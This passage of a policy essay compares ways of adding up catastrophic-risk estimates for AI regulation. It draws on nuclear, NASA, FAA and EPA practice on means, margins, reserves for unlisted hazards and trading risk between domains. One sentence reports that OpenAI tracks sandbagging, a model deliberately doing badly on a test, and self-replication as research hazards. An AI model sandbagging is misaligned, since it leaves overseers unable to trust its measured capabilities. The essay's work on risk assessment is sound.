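The IAEA's *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021) explains that mean frequencies add exactly, whatever the size or shape of the uncertainty in each. Large uncertainty about a small risk also has little effect on the total when another risk is much larger. If one hazard has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and another has 1 in 10 million, the total is 1.001 in 10,000, and even a tenfold error in the second figure would hardly change it.

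Bias is harder to deal with than uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out how the NRC handles it. Analyses of fires and earthquakes tend to be more cautious than analyses of internal faults. To trace the effects of a fire, for example, analysts need to know which cables run through each room. Finding every cable is a lot of work, so they sometimes assume that a safety system is lost when it might survive.

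Suppose a serious fire breaks out in the invented plant's cable room once in 1,000 years. If the analysts assume that it disables all the backup pumps, they might put the chance of core damage at 5%. If they trace the cables and find that one pump would keep working, they might lower that to 1%. The table shows the effect on the total.

| Hazard | Core damage per 100,000 years, cautious fire estimate | The same, realistic fire estimate |
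|---|---|---|
| Internal faults | 2 | 2 |
| Earthquakes | 1 | 1 |
| Fires | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 4 |

With a limit of 5 in 100,000, the plant would fail on the first total and pass on the second. The cautious figure also makes fire look like the main danger, when internal faults are really twice as important. Someone who relied on the first column might spend money on fire doors that would be better spent on pumps. They might also approve a change that doubled the risk from internal faults, because it would raise the total by only 25%, rather than the 50% given by the realistic figures. The IAEA warns that too much caution about one hazard can lead to too little about another.

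Drouin and colleagues still accept adding, but they ask for the result for each hazard alongside the total so that decision-makers can see where the cautious assumptions are. If a plant exceeds a guideline only because of a cautious estimate, its analysts can replace that estimate with a more realistic one. Reporting results separately also works when experts disagree. The NRC plotted the earthquake risk at the Surry plant in Virginia twice, once with estimates from the Livermore laboratory and once with EPRI's. A regulator could likewise report a total for each set of estimates.

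If cautious assessors overestimate every risk and the sum is still below the limit, the true total must be below it too. This reasoning doesn't work for AI estimates, because their biases go both ways. Wisakanto and colleagues use the highest well-justified estimate when assessors disagree, which raises the result, but tests that miss some of a model's capabilities lower it. A regulator who adds one estimate of each kind can't tell whether the total is too high or too low.

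The nuclear analysts also use largely the same model of the plant for every hazard, so the earthquake and fire analyses cover failures of the same pumps. AI analysts have no such common model.

### Medians, means and wide estimates

A regulator also has to decide which number to take from each uncertain estimate. The *median* is the value that the true risk is equally likely to be above or below. The *mean* is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probability. The two can differ greatly for risks that could be very large.

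Suppose analysts study all four domains and reach the same result in each. Their median for the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and they think there is a 5% chance that the true figure is more than ten times as high. They describe their uncertainty with a *lognormal distribution*, a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the risk by a fixed amount. The mean is then

mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

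where σ measures the width of the curve. A 95th percentile ten times the median gives σ = ln 10 ÷ 1.645, or about 1.4, so the mean is about 2.66 times the median. The regulator's limit on the total is 1 in 10,000, or 10 in 100,000.

| Figure taken from each estimate | Each domain, per 100,000 | Sum of four, per 100,000 | Result with a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 4 | Passes |
| Mean | 2.66 | 10.7 | Fails |
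| 95th percentile | 10 | 40 | Fails |

Whether the developer passes depends on which statistic is added, and the law might not specify one. Only the means can properly be added. The sum of the medians is 4, but the median of the total is about 7 if the errors in the four estimates are independent. The sum of the 95th percentiles is too high, because four independent estimates are unlikely all to be far too low at once, and the total's 95th percentile would be about 30.

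The mean is also the right figure for a limit on probability. If analysts are 90% sure that the risk of a disaster is 1 in a million and think there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, they should put the probability of the disaster at about 1 in 10,000. The median, 1 in a million, ignores the 10% chance of a higher risk, which accounts for nearly all of that probability. The IAEA notes that nuclear decisions typically use the mean.

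However, the mean depends heavily on the least likely values, which experts know least about. Suppose the autonomy team is less sure than the others and puts its 95th percentile at 100 times the median instead of ten. Its median stays at 1 in 100,000, but its mean rises to about 50 in 100,000, which brings the total to 58. The total is now almost six times the developer's limit, and nearly all of the excess comes from the autonomy team's greater uncertainty.

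This is defensible, since a regulator should worry more about a risk that might be very large. But it gives developers an incentive to sound confident. If the autonomy team narrowed its range to match the others, its mean would fall from 50 to 2.66 without any change to the AI systems. A regulator who uses means therefore has to check how wide the ranges are and whether the experts' past ranges have usually contained the true value, but there is no such record for autonomy catastrophes.

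### What quantitative AI risk models deliver

SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded developers' frameworks, has tried to produce the kind of estimate a numerical limit requires. Murray, Quarks and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing by amateurs and espionage by the most capable states, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). For each, they calculated expected yearly damage with much the same formula that Anterola and colleagues used, but estimated the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker separately.

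The team divided the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then taking control of more machines. They asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks up to a certain difficulty. Nine security experts answered these questions for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies in a two-round Delphi survey. This one scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model play five different security specialists. They then drew random values from the stated ranges to show how uncertain the final damage figure was.

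In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The uncertainty was large even in cyber, the domain with the best data. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The mean of the human experts' distribution was above its 75th percentile. This is also true of the invented lognormal estimates, so a 95th percentile ten times the median is probably not an exaggeration. The human experts' estimates also became more skewed as they considered more capable AI. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

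In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts thought the tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But the experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the team had used for attacks without AI, which lowered the mean. So the calculated risk fell partly because the experts sounded more certain, as it would for the invented autonomy team.

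These results are in dollars of expected damage a year, and a regulator cannot convert them into the chance of a catastrophe. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean a million thefts of $1,000 each or a 1 in 1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar blackout, and only the blackout would be a catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the general method, says that its approach probably understates the total where rare events cause much of the damage. It recommends modeling such extreme events separately. A limit on catastrophic risk would depend mainly on that separate model.

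The method also simplifies how the factors are related. If attacks become more likely to succeed, more people will probably attempt them, but the models don't include this link. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak, with 10 attempts a year and a 10% chance of success, or strong, with 100 attempts and a 50% chance. The expected number of successful attacks is then 25.5 a year, but multiplying the average number of attempts, 55, by the average chance of success, 30%, gives only 16.5. The cyber estimate would therefore be too low even before it was added to estimates from other domains.

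Murray, Barrett and colleagues intend their method to also work for biological weapons and loss of control, but they have tested it most extensively on cyberattacks. For biology, they cite estimates by Righetti and by Halstead and Righetti of how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would be, given a hypothetical test result. One such result is that AI helps an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates synthesize a virus as complex as influenza. To use such an estimate in a total, a regulator would still need to know whether AI helps that much and how often such an epidemic would kill 1,000 people.

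Analysts can check estimates of biological risk against the lack of attacks in recent years, which puts an upper bound on the risk so far. Murray and colleagues note that estimates for loss of control don't even have a baseline level of risk without AI to start from.

### How people judge parts and wholes

Most of these figures come from human judgment, and people's estimates for the parts of a category often don't add up to their estimate for the whole. In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported an experiment in which students estimated the share of American deaths from different causes. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but when the psychologists asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32%, while the separate estimates for accidents, homicides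 and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

Tversky and Koehler explained that people judge how likely an event is from its description, and that a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind. An AI regulator could therefore get a higher total by asking four panels about one domain each than by asking one panel about all catastrophes, and a still higher total by asking about twenty pathways.

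The experiment does not show which method is more accurate. About 92% of deaths were natural and 8% unnatural, so the detailed questions made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones. A regulator could ask experts for the total both ways and have them reconsider their estimates if the two totals are far apart. People also tend to underestimate a catch-all category such as "other causes", so adding one to the list does not guarantee a complete total.

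The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked participants about both individual hazards and total risk. They included specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The AI forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but the way the estimates add up is still instructive. The superforecasters' median estimates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. These add up to less than 0.5%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%.

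For a lesser catastrophe, the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the specialists' figures differed in the other direction. Their medians were 12% for AI, 8% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pathogens, which add up to 23%, more than their median of 20% for the total.

Neither gap proves that the forecasters were inconsistent. Medians don't necessarily add up even if each person's answers do. The total for extinction also includes causes that the three questions left out, which would raise it, while one catastrophe can involve several causes, which would make the sum too high. In addition, specialists gave the estimates for each field, but the full group gave the total. To check an expert panel for consistency, a regulator would need each person's answers and would have to compare means.

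### Separate limits need the same estimates

Numerical limits for each domain don't avoid these problems. If the regulator in the lognormal example split its limit of 10 in 100,000 into four equal shares, each domain would have a cap of 2.5 in 100,000. The developer would pass all four checks if it reported its medians of 1 and fail all four if it reported its means of 2.66. Leaving out the link between attempts and success would still make the cyber estimate too low if cyber had its own cap. Someone who thinks these estimates are too poor to add should also hesitate to compare each one with a separate limit.

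Separate limits keep a bad estimate in one domain from obscuring a good one in another. A regulator can keep this advantage and still have a total by publishing each domain's figure, the sum for the domains with reasonable evidence, and the sum for all of them. Drouin and colleagues ask nuclear analysts to do much the same.

Capability thresholds are a more serious alternative, because a developer can check them without estimating any probabilities. But they still allow some total risk, whether or not anyone estimates it.

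The objection is right that a sum can't settle every case, because a very wide range for autonomy makes the range for the total just as wide. Even the FAA, with much better data, trusted only one significant figure of its total. But the regulator can reduce avoidable differences between the estimates by requiring every team to report a mean, use realistic assumptions, and apply the same severity line, period and treatment of safeguards. Each team could report its cautious estimate separately. The remaining differences would mostly reflect real uncertainty about the risks, and the sum would show which domain contributed most to the total and where further research would help most.

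A regulator can also use a rough sum to reach a decision when the autonomy estimate is very poor. In the lognormal example, the means for the biological, chemical and cyber domains add up to about 8 in 100,000, which leaves about 2 in 100,000 of the total limit for autonomy. The regulator can then ask the autonomy specialists whether they believe the risk is that low. If the most optimistic of them puts the mean at 5 in 100,000, the developer is over the limit, even if the specialists disagree about whether the figure is 5 or 500 in 100,000.

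## Hazards that are not on the list

A regulator can work with even a very rough estimate for autonomy, but has no estimate for a hazard that nobody has thought of. If hospitals around the world used the same AI model to set drug doses, a flaw in it could kill 5,000 patients before anyone saw the pattern. This disaster would fall outside all four domains, because nobody would have made a pathogen or toxic agent or attacked a network, and the model would have stayed under human control.

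If a hazard is not on the list, none of the four separate caps limits it. The developer would comply with every cap even after the hazard killed people, and the regulator would have to write a fifth cap before it could enforce a limit on that hazard. California's SB 53 would have the same problem, because its definition of catastrophic risk lists the kinds of event that count.

An aggregate limit on events that kill at least 1,000 people "from any cause" is worded broadly enough to cover the dosing flaw. But the regulator compares the limit with a sum of estimates for known hazards, and the flaw adds nothing to that sum until somebody discovers it. After that, the wording lets the regulator demand an estimate and count it against the existing limit. A total limit that lists its hazards lacks this advantage. The FAA's launch rule lists three hazards, and the agency decides about any others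 case by case.

Another option under a two-level limit is to assign less than the whole total to the listed hazards. The unassigned part is a *reserve* that leaves room for unlisted hazards before anyone knows what they are.

Risks can also be missed within a listed domain. Biologists may overlook one route to a pandemic, or list it but badly underestimate its risk. The biological cap nominally covers that route, but the developer's reported estimate is too low.

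### How the lists have changed

AI developers' lists of hazards are only a few years old and have already changed. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a combined class of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also committed OpenAI to keep searching for "unknown unknowns" (categories of catastrophic risk not yet identified).

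The April 2025 version has only three tracked categories. OpenAI studies five more hazards as "Research Categories" but has not set thresholds for them. These include nuclear and radiological threats, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help, and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI now deals with it through its rules for model behavior and customer use, such as a ban on political campaigning. The move is defensible, since the harm from persuasion mostly builds up over many conversations and seldom looks like a single catastrophe. But Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework five months later, and the EU's code of practice requires every signatory to assess the same risk.

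Dropping a hazard category under separate caps removes its cap and lowers the sum of the caps. The rule then appears to permit less risk, although the public is just as exposed. Under a total limit that covers any cause, the developer still has to count that risk, however it categorizes hazards.

The EU code has the most explicit procedure for finding new hazards. Under Measure 2.1, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also draw up their own list of other risks, starting from the broad headings in Appendix 1, such as risks to public health and to society as a whole, and considering what they know about similar models, including past incidents. A conscientious developer would probably find the dosing flaw under public health. The code also calls for open-ended testing,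 in which testers look for unexpected behavior or abilities without a particular hazard in mind.

This procedure should reduce the number of unknown hazards. Most of the industry was not doing even this in 2025, when the frameworks SaferAI graded scored close to zero on finding unknown risks. But the code lets the developer decide which of the hazards it finds are serious enough to assess further, and it makes no allowance for hazards the search misses.

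### What people put under "all other problems"

The obvious remedy is to add a line for "all other hazards" to the estimate and ask experts to fill it in. The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested how well people do this, using a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. They published the experiment in 1978 and describe it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

One group of college students saw a fault tree with six main causes: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six causes missing. All the students read in their instructions that the main categories probably did not cover all the possibilities. They then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

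Students who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing causes into the last branch, "all other problems". Those who saw the full tree assigned 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". With the first three branches removed, the last one should have grown to 46.8%, the sum of all four. The psychologists repeated this part of the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

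| Group | Branches missing | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students with the first shortened tree moved only about 16% of the missing share into the last branch, and those with the second moved about 28%. They gave most of the rest to the causes they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% in the first shortened tree.

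The mechanics accounted for about 41% of the missing share, so Slovic and colleagues are a little harsh in calling them almost as insensitive as the students, but the mechanics still left out more than half of it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not correct fully for the missing branches.

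Psychologists disagree about the reason. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations, which are roughly that the missing causes may not come to mind (availability), that people may be unsure what belongs in which branch (ambiguity), or that they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Credibility would be a fairly sensible reason for a small "other" branch when a mechanic drew the tree, but a poor one for AI, because nobody has seen enough catastrophes to know the main causes.

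In a second experiment by Slovic and colleagues, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that a starting failure from any cause was less likely. This result is more worrying for a limit on the total, because an expert panel with a short list of AI hazards may give low figures for both "other" and the total, and comparing the two would not reveal the mistake.

### NASA's experience with unknown risks

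Engineers can account for unforeseen hazards by looking at how wrong earlier risk estimates turned out to be, rather than by asking people to imagine those hazards. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, does this for spacecraft and other complex machines. NASA funded the work and includes much of it in its safety handbook.

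Space projects routinely keep reserves of money, time and weight because early estimates have proved too low. The Hubble telescope, for example, cost more than three times its original estimate. But NASA's policies have not required engineers to leave a margin between the calculated chance of losing a crew and the safety limit. Benjamin and colleagues argue that leaving no margin amounts to assuming that the risks missing from the calculation are small.

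The Space Shuttle shows how far off that assumption can be. In 1982, one firm put the chance of losing the crew on a flight at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. After the *Columbia* accident in 2003, NASA's full analyses put it between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90. Analysts then used the later model to estimate the risk at earlier launches. Benjamin and colleagues removed what engineers had learned from the two fatal accidents, which gave an estimate of what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. The actual risk just before the *Challenger* accident in 1986 was about five times that estimate.

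Both shuttle accidents came from listed hazards. Engineers already knew that rubber seals could fail in the cold, which caused the *Challenger* accident, and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, which caused the *Columbia* accident. They had underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well. New dangers also appeared during the program. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a workplace safety directive, more debris hit the orbiter and the risk to the crew rose by about 80%.

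Other machines have similar records. Across 19 families of rockets, 28% of early launches failed, compared with about 7% in the long run. A major American study in 1975 predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of nuclear reactor operation. By the end of 2012, three had occurred in about 15,000 reactor years, roughly four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues count only one of the three, Fukushima, as a known risk. The other two, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, involved instrument and operator failures that the analyses of the time had left out.

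Benjamin and colleagues summarize this record as a *margin ratio*, the risk from unknown and underestimated causes divided by the known risk. If the limit covers all causes, then

limit on known risk = total limit ÷ (1 + margin ratio).

The table shows their suggested ratios and applies them to a total limit of 10 in 100,000 a year.

| Conditions | Margin ratio | Limit on known risk | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
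| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and the risk has leveled off | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | About 1 | 5 | 5 |
| New technology and time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and schedule | About 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| New technology and time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | 2 | 8 |
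| The same with extreme time pressure and a very hierarchical management | Up to 9 | 1 | 9 |

AI developers build new kinds of system in a hurry to keep up with their competitors, so most of them would be in one of the last three rows. A ratio of 4, which Benjamin and colleagues call typical for complex systems with little operating history, would leave a fifth of the total for all the listed hazards together.

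NASA does not require anyone to use these suggested ratios. The evidence for them is weaker than it looks in the table. With only three reactor accidents, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 reactor years, so the 1975 prediction might have been right. Two of the three accidents also happened outside the United States, in reactors that the study did not cover. Some judgment also went into the figures. The Delta, the rocket used for the second row, had almost no excess risk at first because it was built from a predecessor whose faults engineers had already found, but the suggested ratio is still about 1.

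An AI regulator that borrows the ratios faces two further problems. Benjamin and colleagues intend the ratios for systems that engineers have analyzed thoroughly, and warn against using them where analysts have knowingly left out important sources of risk. Most AI estimates do leave some out, so the right ratio could be higher. But a good part of NASA's margin covers listed hazards that were underestimated. A developer that reports the mean of a wide range has already allowed for some of that error, so adding the full margin would count it twice.

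### Margins and reserves in water law

American water regulators write an allowance for ignorance directly into their limits. When a river remains too polluted even though factories and sewage plants use the treatment the law demands, the state calculates a *total maximum daily load* for the pollutant, the most that can enter the river each day without breaking the water quality standard. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* gives the formula:

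total maximum daily load = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS.

The first term adds up the shares of sources that need a discharge permit, such as sewage plants. The second adds up the shares of everything else, including farm runoff and what enters the river naturally. MOS is the margin of safety. The Clean Water Act requires this margin to account for "any lack of knowledge" about how discharges affect the water (quoted in a court ruling in Environmental Law Reporter, 2002).

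A state can build the margin into its calculation by making cautious assumptions, or it can set aside part of the load. EPA's *Guidance for Water Quality-based Decisions* (1991) treats cautious assumptions as the normal method, with a separate amount added when they are not enough. *Third Party TMDLs* (Werbach, 2010), a set of slides by an EPA official, describes a river that can take 100 pounds of a pollutant, with 15 pounds set aside as the margin, 25 for permitted sources and 60 for the rest. Separate margins have ranged from 5% to more than 40% of the load, and there is no standard figure.

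For AI, a separate margin for unlisted hazards would be better than cautious assumptions within each estimate, because anyone can see it. A regulator cannot easily tell how much margin several teams have built into their assumptions, and this hidden caution distorts comparisons between domains, as it does in estimates of fire risk at nuclear plants.

States can also keep some of the load for sources that do not exist yet. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Overview of TMDLs* adds a fourth term, *reserve capacity*, for future growth. An old Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources rule defines it as the part of the load kept for new or expanding point sources. If a town builds a second sewage plant, the state can give it a share of the reserve without reducing the first plant's share.

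Werbach warns states not to confuse the margin with the reserve. The margin covers errors about pollution that may already be in the river, so it "can't be used later" for growth. But for certain pollutants, a rule published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes (2017) includes the portion for future growth in the margin of safety.

Ideally, a limit on total AI risk would include both a margin for errors in the listed estimates and a reserve for new hazards. If biologists have underestimated the risk in their domain by 1 in 100,000, the public already bears that extra risk, and the margin keeps the true total within the limit. If a regulator later gives the margin to a newly invented kind of AI system, it no longer covers the biologists' error. In practice nobody can separate the margin and the reserve very well, since a hazard discovered this year may have existed for years.

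In water regulation, EPA says that a lack of information about some kinds of pollution is no reason to delay action. States may give poorly understood sources a "gross allotment", a rough share, then monitor the water and revise the shares if it does not meet the standard. An AI regulator could likewise revise its shares on a schedule, but it would have to rely on incidents, near misses and new test results, because it couldn't wait for a catastrophe to find out that its first shares were wrong.

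Limits on drinking water use a still simpler method. People take in many chemicals from food and air as well as from water, so EPA normally gives water only part of the daily dose that it considers safe:

limit in water = safe dose per kilogram × body weight ÷ water drunk per day × share for water.

For a hypothetical chemical with a safe daily dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, a 70-kilogram adult who drinks two liters of water a day would get the whole dose if the water contained 0.35 milligrams per liter. When EPA lacks good data on other sources of exposure, it usually allots water 20% of the dose, which makes the limit 0.07 milligrams per liter. With good data, water's share may be higher, but generally not above 80%, or 0.28 milligrams per liter in this example. The remaining 20% protects people whose exposure is higher than the data suggest, and EPA does not have to identify the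 source of that exposure.

### What happens when somebody finds a fifth hazard

The same idea works for AI. Suppose a regulator sets a total limit of 10 in 100,000 a year, gives each of the four domains 2, and keeps 2 in reserve. Somebody then discovers the dosing flaw and similar faults in medical AI systems, and analysts estimate that the yearly chance of a catastrophe from them is 1.5 in 100,000.

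The regulator can give the new hazard part of the reserve or cut the other hazards' shares to make room. The table compares these choices with the case where the regulator assigned the whole total at the start.

| Situation | Each of the four domains | Medical AI | Reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve of 2, before the discovery | 2 | Unknown | 2 | 10 |
| Draw on the reserve | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
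| Cut the other shares | 1.625 | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
| No reserve, before any cut | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 11.5 |
| No reserve, after cutting the shares | 2.125 | 1.5 | 0 | 10 |

The fourth row shows the main benefit of a reserve. The medical hazard existed before anyone noticed it, so without a reserve, a developer at all four caps was already exposing the public to a risk of 11.5 in 100,000, above the limit, and nobody could have known. With the reserve, the true total was 9.5 even while the hazard was unknown.

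Drawing on the reserve is quick. The other four teams don't have to change their safeguards, and a developer that finds a new hazard in its own models loses nothing by reporting it. If the regulator cuts the shares instead, each one falls by about 19%, and a developer that was exactly at its biological cap is now over it. Staff who expect this may prefer not to search thoroughly for new hazards.

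But the reserve is now only 0.5, and finding one unlisted hazard gives little reason to expect fewer of them. Space engineers could reduce their margins over time because they kept flying much the same vehicle and fixed each flaw when it appeared. In the rocket programs that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the total risk of loss halved after about 40 flights. AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new model may bring hazards that the previous one did not have.

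A sensible compromise is to draw on the reserve at once and refill it at the next scheduled review by lowering the other shares. This gives the developer time to improve its safeguards and keeps the reserve from gradually running out. A larger new hazard would require cuts sooner. If it came to 3 in 100,000, for example, it would use up the whole reserve, and the regulator would also have to cut each of the other shares to 1.75 in 100,000.

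The regulator also needs a rule about what counts as new. Otherwise a developer that exceeds its cyber share could rename some of its cyber risk as a fifth hazard and count it against the reserve. The reserve should cover only pathways outside all the listed domains. If biologists discover a route to a pandemic that they had missed, the added risk should count against the biological share, even if the developer then fails.

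Separate caps have no equivalent of any of this. Adding a fifth cap of 1.5 to four caps of 2 would raise the permitted total from 8 to 9.5.

### Whether a reserve can be checked

The strongest complaint about reserves is that nobody can verify them. An inspector can ask for evidence that the chance of a biological catastrophe is below 2 in 100,000, but nobody can show that the combined chance of catastrophe from all the unlisted hazards is below that figure. The regulator may have picked the size of the reserve because it was convenient, and a developer can fairly object to spending money to protect an allowance for hazards that might not exist.

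The reply is that a reserve works by tightening the limits on the listed hazards, which the regulator can check as well as it can check any estimate. Holding back 2 lowers each domain's share from 2.5 to 2, which protects the public even if the unknown risk is above 2. If the unknown risk is 5, a developer that reaches every cap creates a true risk of 13 instead of 15, which still exceeds the limit but by less.

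That reply is correct but limited, because stricter caps on known hazards may do nothing about unknown ones. A better filter for questions about pathogens would not have caught the dosing flaw. Benjamin and colleagues note that fixing a known problem often reduces other risks too, if the fix is general enough. After *Columbia*, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs also showed damage from tiny meteoroids. For AI, the equivalents would be releasing a model to a few users first, watching for unusual patterns of harm, and being able to withdraw the model quickly.

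A regulator could encourage such measures by copying the structure of NASA's table, where the margin depends on conditions that an outsider can examine, such as time pressure, new technology and the priority that managers give to safety. The regulator might hold back a smaller reserve, leaving larger shares for the listed hazards, if an AI developer openly tests its models for unexpected behavior and releases them in stages. An inspector could check those practices without having to measure a risk that nobody can describe. For some time, though, the regulator would be guessing how much the practices reduce unknown risk.

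### How large a reserve should be

Past surprises are a better basis for the size of the reserve than a round number. An analyst could estimate today's risk from every known hazard and see how much of it comes from hazards that were not on developers' lists three years ago. If today's total is 8 in 100,000 and the newer hazards account for 2 of it, they make up a quarter of the risk. Reserving the same share of a total limit of 10 in 100,000 would set aside 2.5 for hazards not yet listed.

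This method works only if the analyst counts pathways rather than category headings. For example, AI self-improvement has a new heading in OpenAI's 2025 framework, but the earlier category of model autonomy already included some of it. The method also relies on present estimates, which are poor, and three years may be too short for the worst surprises to appear.

Incidents would provide evidence sooner. For each serious accident or near miss involving AI, investigators could record whether any scenario in the developer's risk assessment had covered it. If 3 out of 20 were not covered, a reserve of 15% would be a starting point. By the same measure, the three reactor accidents would suggest a reserve of two-thirds, because two of them fell outside what analysts had considered. Small incidents may have different causes than catastrophes do, so a regulator should not treat a low figure as strong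 evidence that a small reserve is enough.

The reserve of 2 in the example is a quarter of the 8 assigned to listed hazards, a margin ratio of 0.25. Benjamin and colleagues suggest a much higher ratio, between 1 and 4, for most new systems. A ratio of 4 would leave each domain a share of 0.5 in 100,000, which developers would find hard to meet and probably impossible to demonstrate. A regulator could reasonably begin by reserving a fifth of the total, the portion that EPA holds back from drinking water even when its data are good, and publish the record of surprises so that others can argue for a larger reserve.

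## Trading risk between domains, and who enforces the limit

Once a regulator has set a total and held part of it in reserve, it must decide whether a developer may move the rest between domains. Under an aggregate limit, a developer that relaxes its biological filters, perhaps because they keep blocking legitimate researchers, can make up for it with stronger defenses against cyber misuse. Separate caps forbid this, because a developer that exceeds the biological cap can't use spare room under the cyber cap. A two-level limit allows some trading if the domain caps add up to more than the total.

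### What trading saves

Suppose a developer's models create a yearly catastrophe risk of 20 in a million from cyberattacks and another 20 in a million from biology. Lowering the cyber risk by 1 in a million costs $1 million, while the same reduction in biological risk costs $10 million. The regulator wants to halve the combined risk, from 40 in a million to 20.

With a cap of 10 in a million on each domain, the developer spends $10 million on cyber and $100 million on biology, or $110 million altogether. With a limit only on the total, the developer can remove all the cyber risk for $20 million and do nothing about biology. The public faces the same total risk either way, but under the total limit all of it is biological, and the biological risk is twice the domain cap.

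A regulator who allows trading can require a much lower total risk at the same cost, using the saving to reduce risk instead of leaving it with the developer. With the same $110 million, the developer could remove all the cyber risk and cut the biological risk by 9 in a million, which would leave a total of 11 in a million.

A developer generally reaches a given total risk most cheaply when the *marginal cost*, the cost of the next small reduction, is equal in every domain. If the next reduction costs $3 million in cyber and one of the same size costs $8 million in biology, the developer can save $5 million by reducing risk slightly more in cyber and slightly less in biology. It can repeat this until the two costs are equal or one domain has no risk left to remove.

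If each further reduction in risk costs the same as the last, the costs in the two domains never become equal, so all the effort goes into one domain. In practice, costs usually rise as the developer removes more risk. A simple filter stops careless people at little cost, but those who get past it are more persistent, and stopping them takes more work. Suppose instead that, after the developer has cut the cyber risk by x in a million, the next reduction of 1 in a million costs x million dollars, while after the same cut in biology it costs 4x million dollars. The table compares the two sets of costs under three rules.

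| Rule | Constant costs: cyber and biological risk left, per million | Cost | Rising costs: cyber and biological risk left, per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10 in each domain | 10 and 10 | $110 million | 10 and 10 | $250 million |
| Total of 20 | 0 and 20 | $20 million | 4 and 16 | $160 million |
| Total of 20, with neither domain above 15 | 5 and 15 | $65 million | 5 and 15 | $162.5 million |

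If each further reduction costs more than the last, the developer cuts the cyber risk by 16 and the biological risk by 4, at which point the next reduction would cost $16 million in either domain. Trading still saves money, but the result is less lopsided. Capping the risk in each domain at 15 then adds only $2.5 million to the cost, so a regulator worried about concentrated risk can get some protection against it for little money.

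Some safeguards don't fit this calculation. Better protection against the theft of model weights lowers risk in several domains at once, and nobody can say how much of its cost should be assigned to biology. Other costs come in jumps, because a developer has to build a whole monitoring system before getting any benefit.

### The bubble policy for air pollution

American air regulators have tried this kind of trading. In the 1970s they usually set a separate limit for each chimney, vent or furnace in a factory. In December 1979, the EPA began to let a company treat a whole plant as if it were under a bubble with a single opening. The company could emit more of a pollutant from one chimney if it cut the same pollutant by at least as much elsewhere in the plant.

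Companies saved money, though less than economists had hoped. In *Where Did All the Markets Go?* (1989), Robert Hahn and Gordon Hester counted about 130 approved bubbles and estimated that they had saved around $435 million. Only two involved trades between different companies. Hahn and Hester judged the effect on air quality to be insignificant, so the policy mostly reduced costs while leaving pollution about the same.

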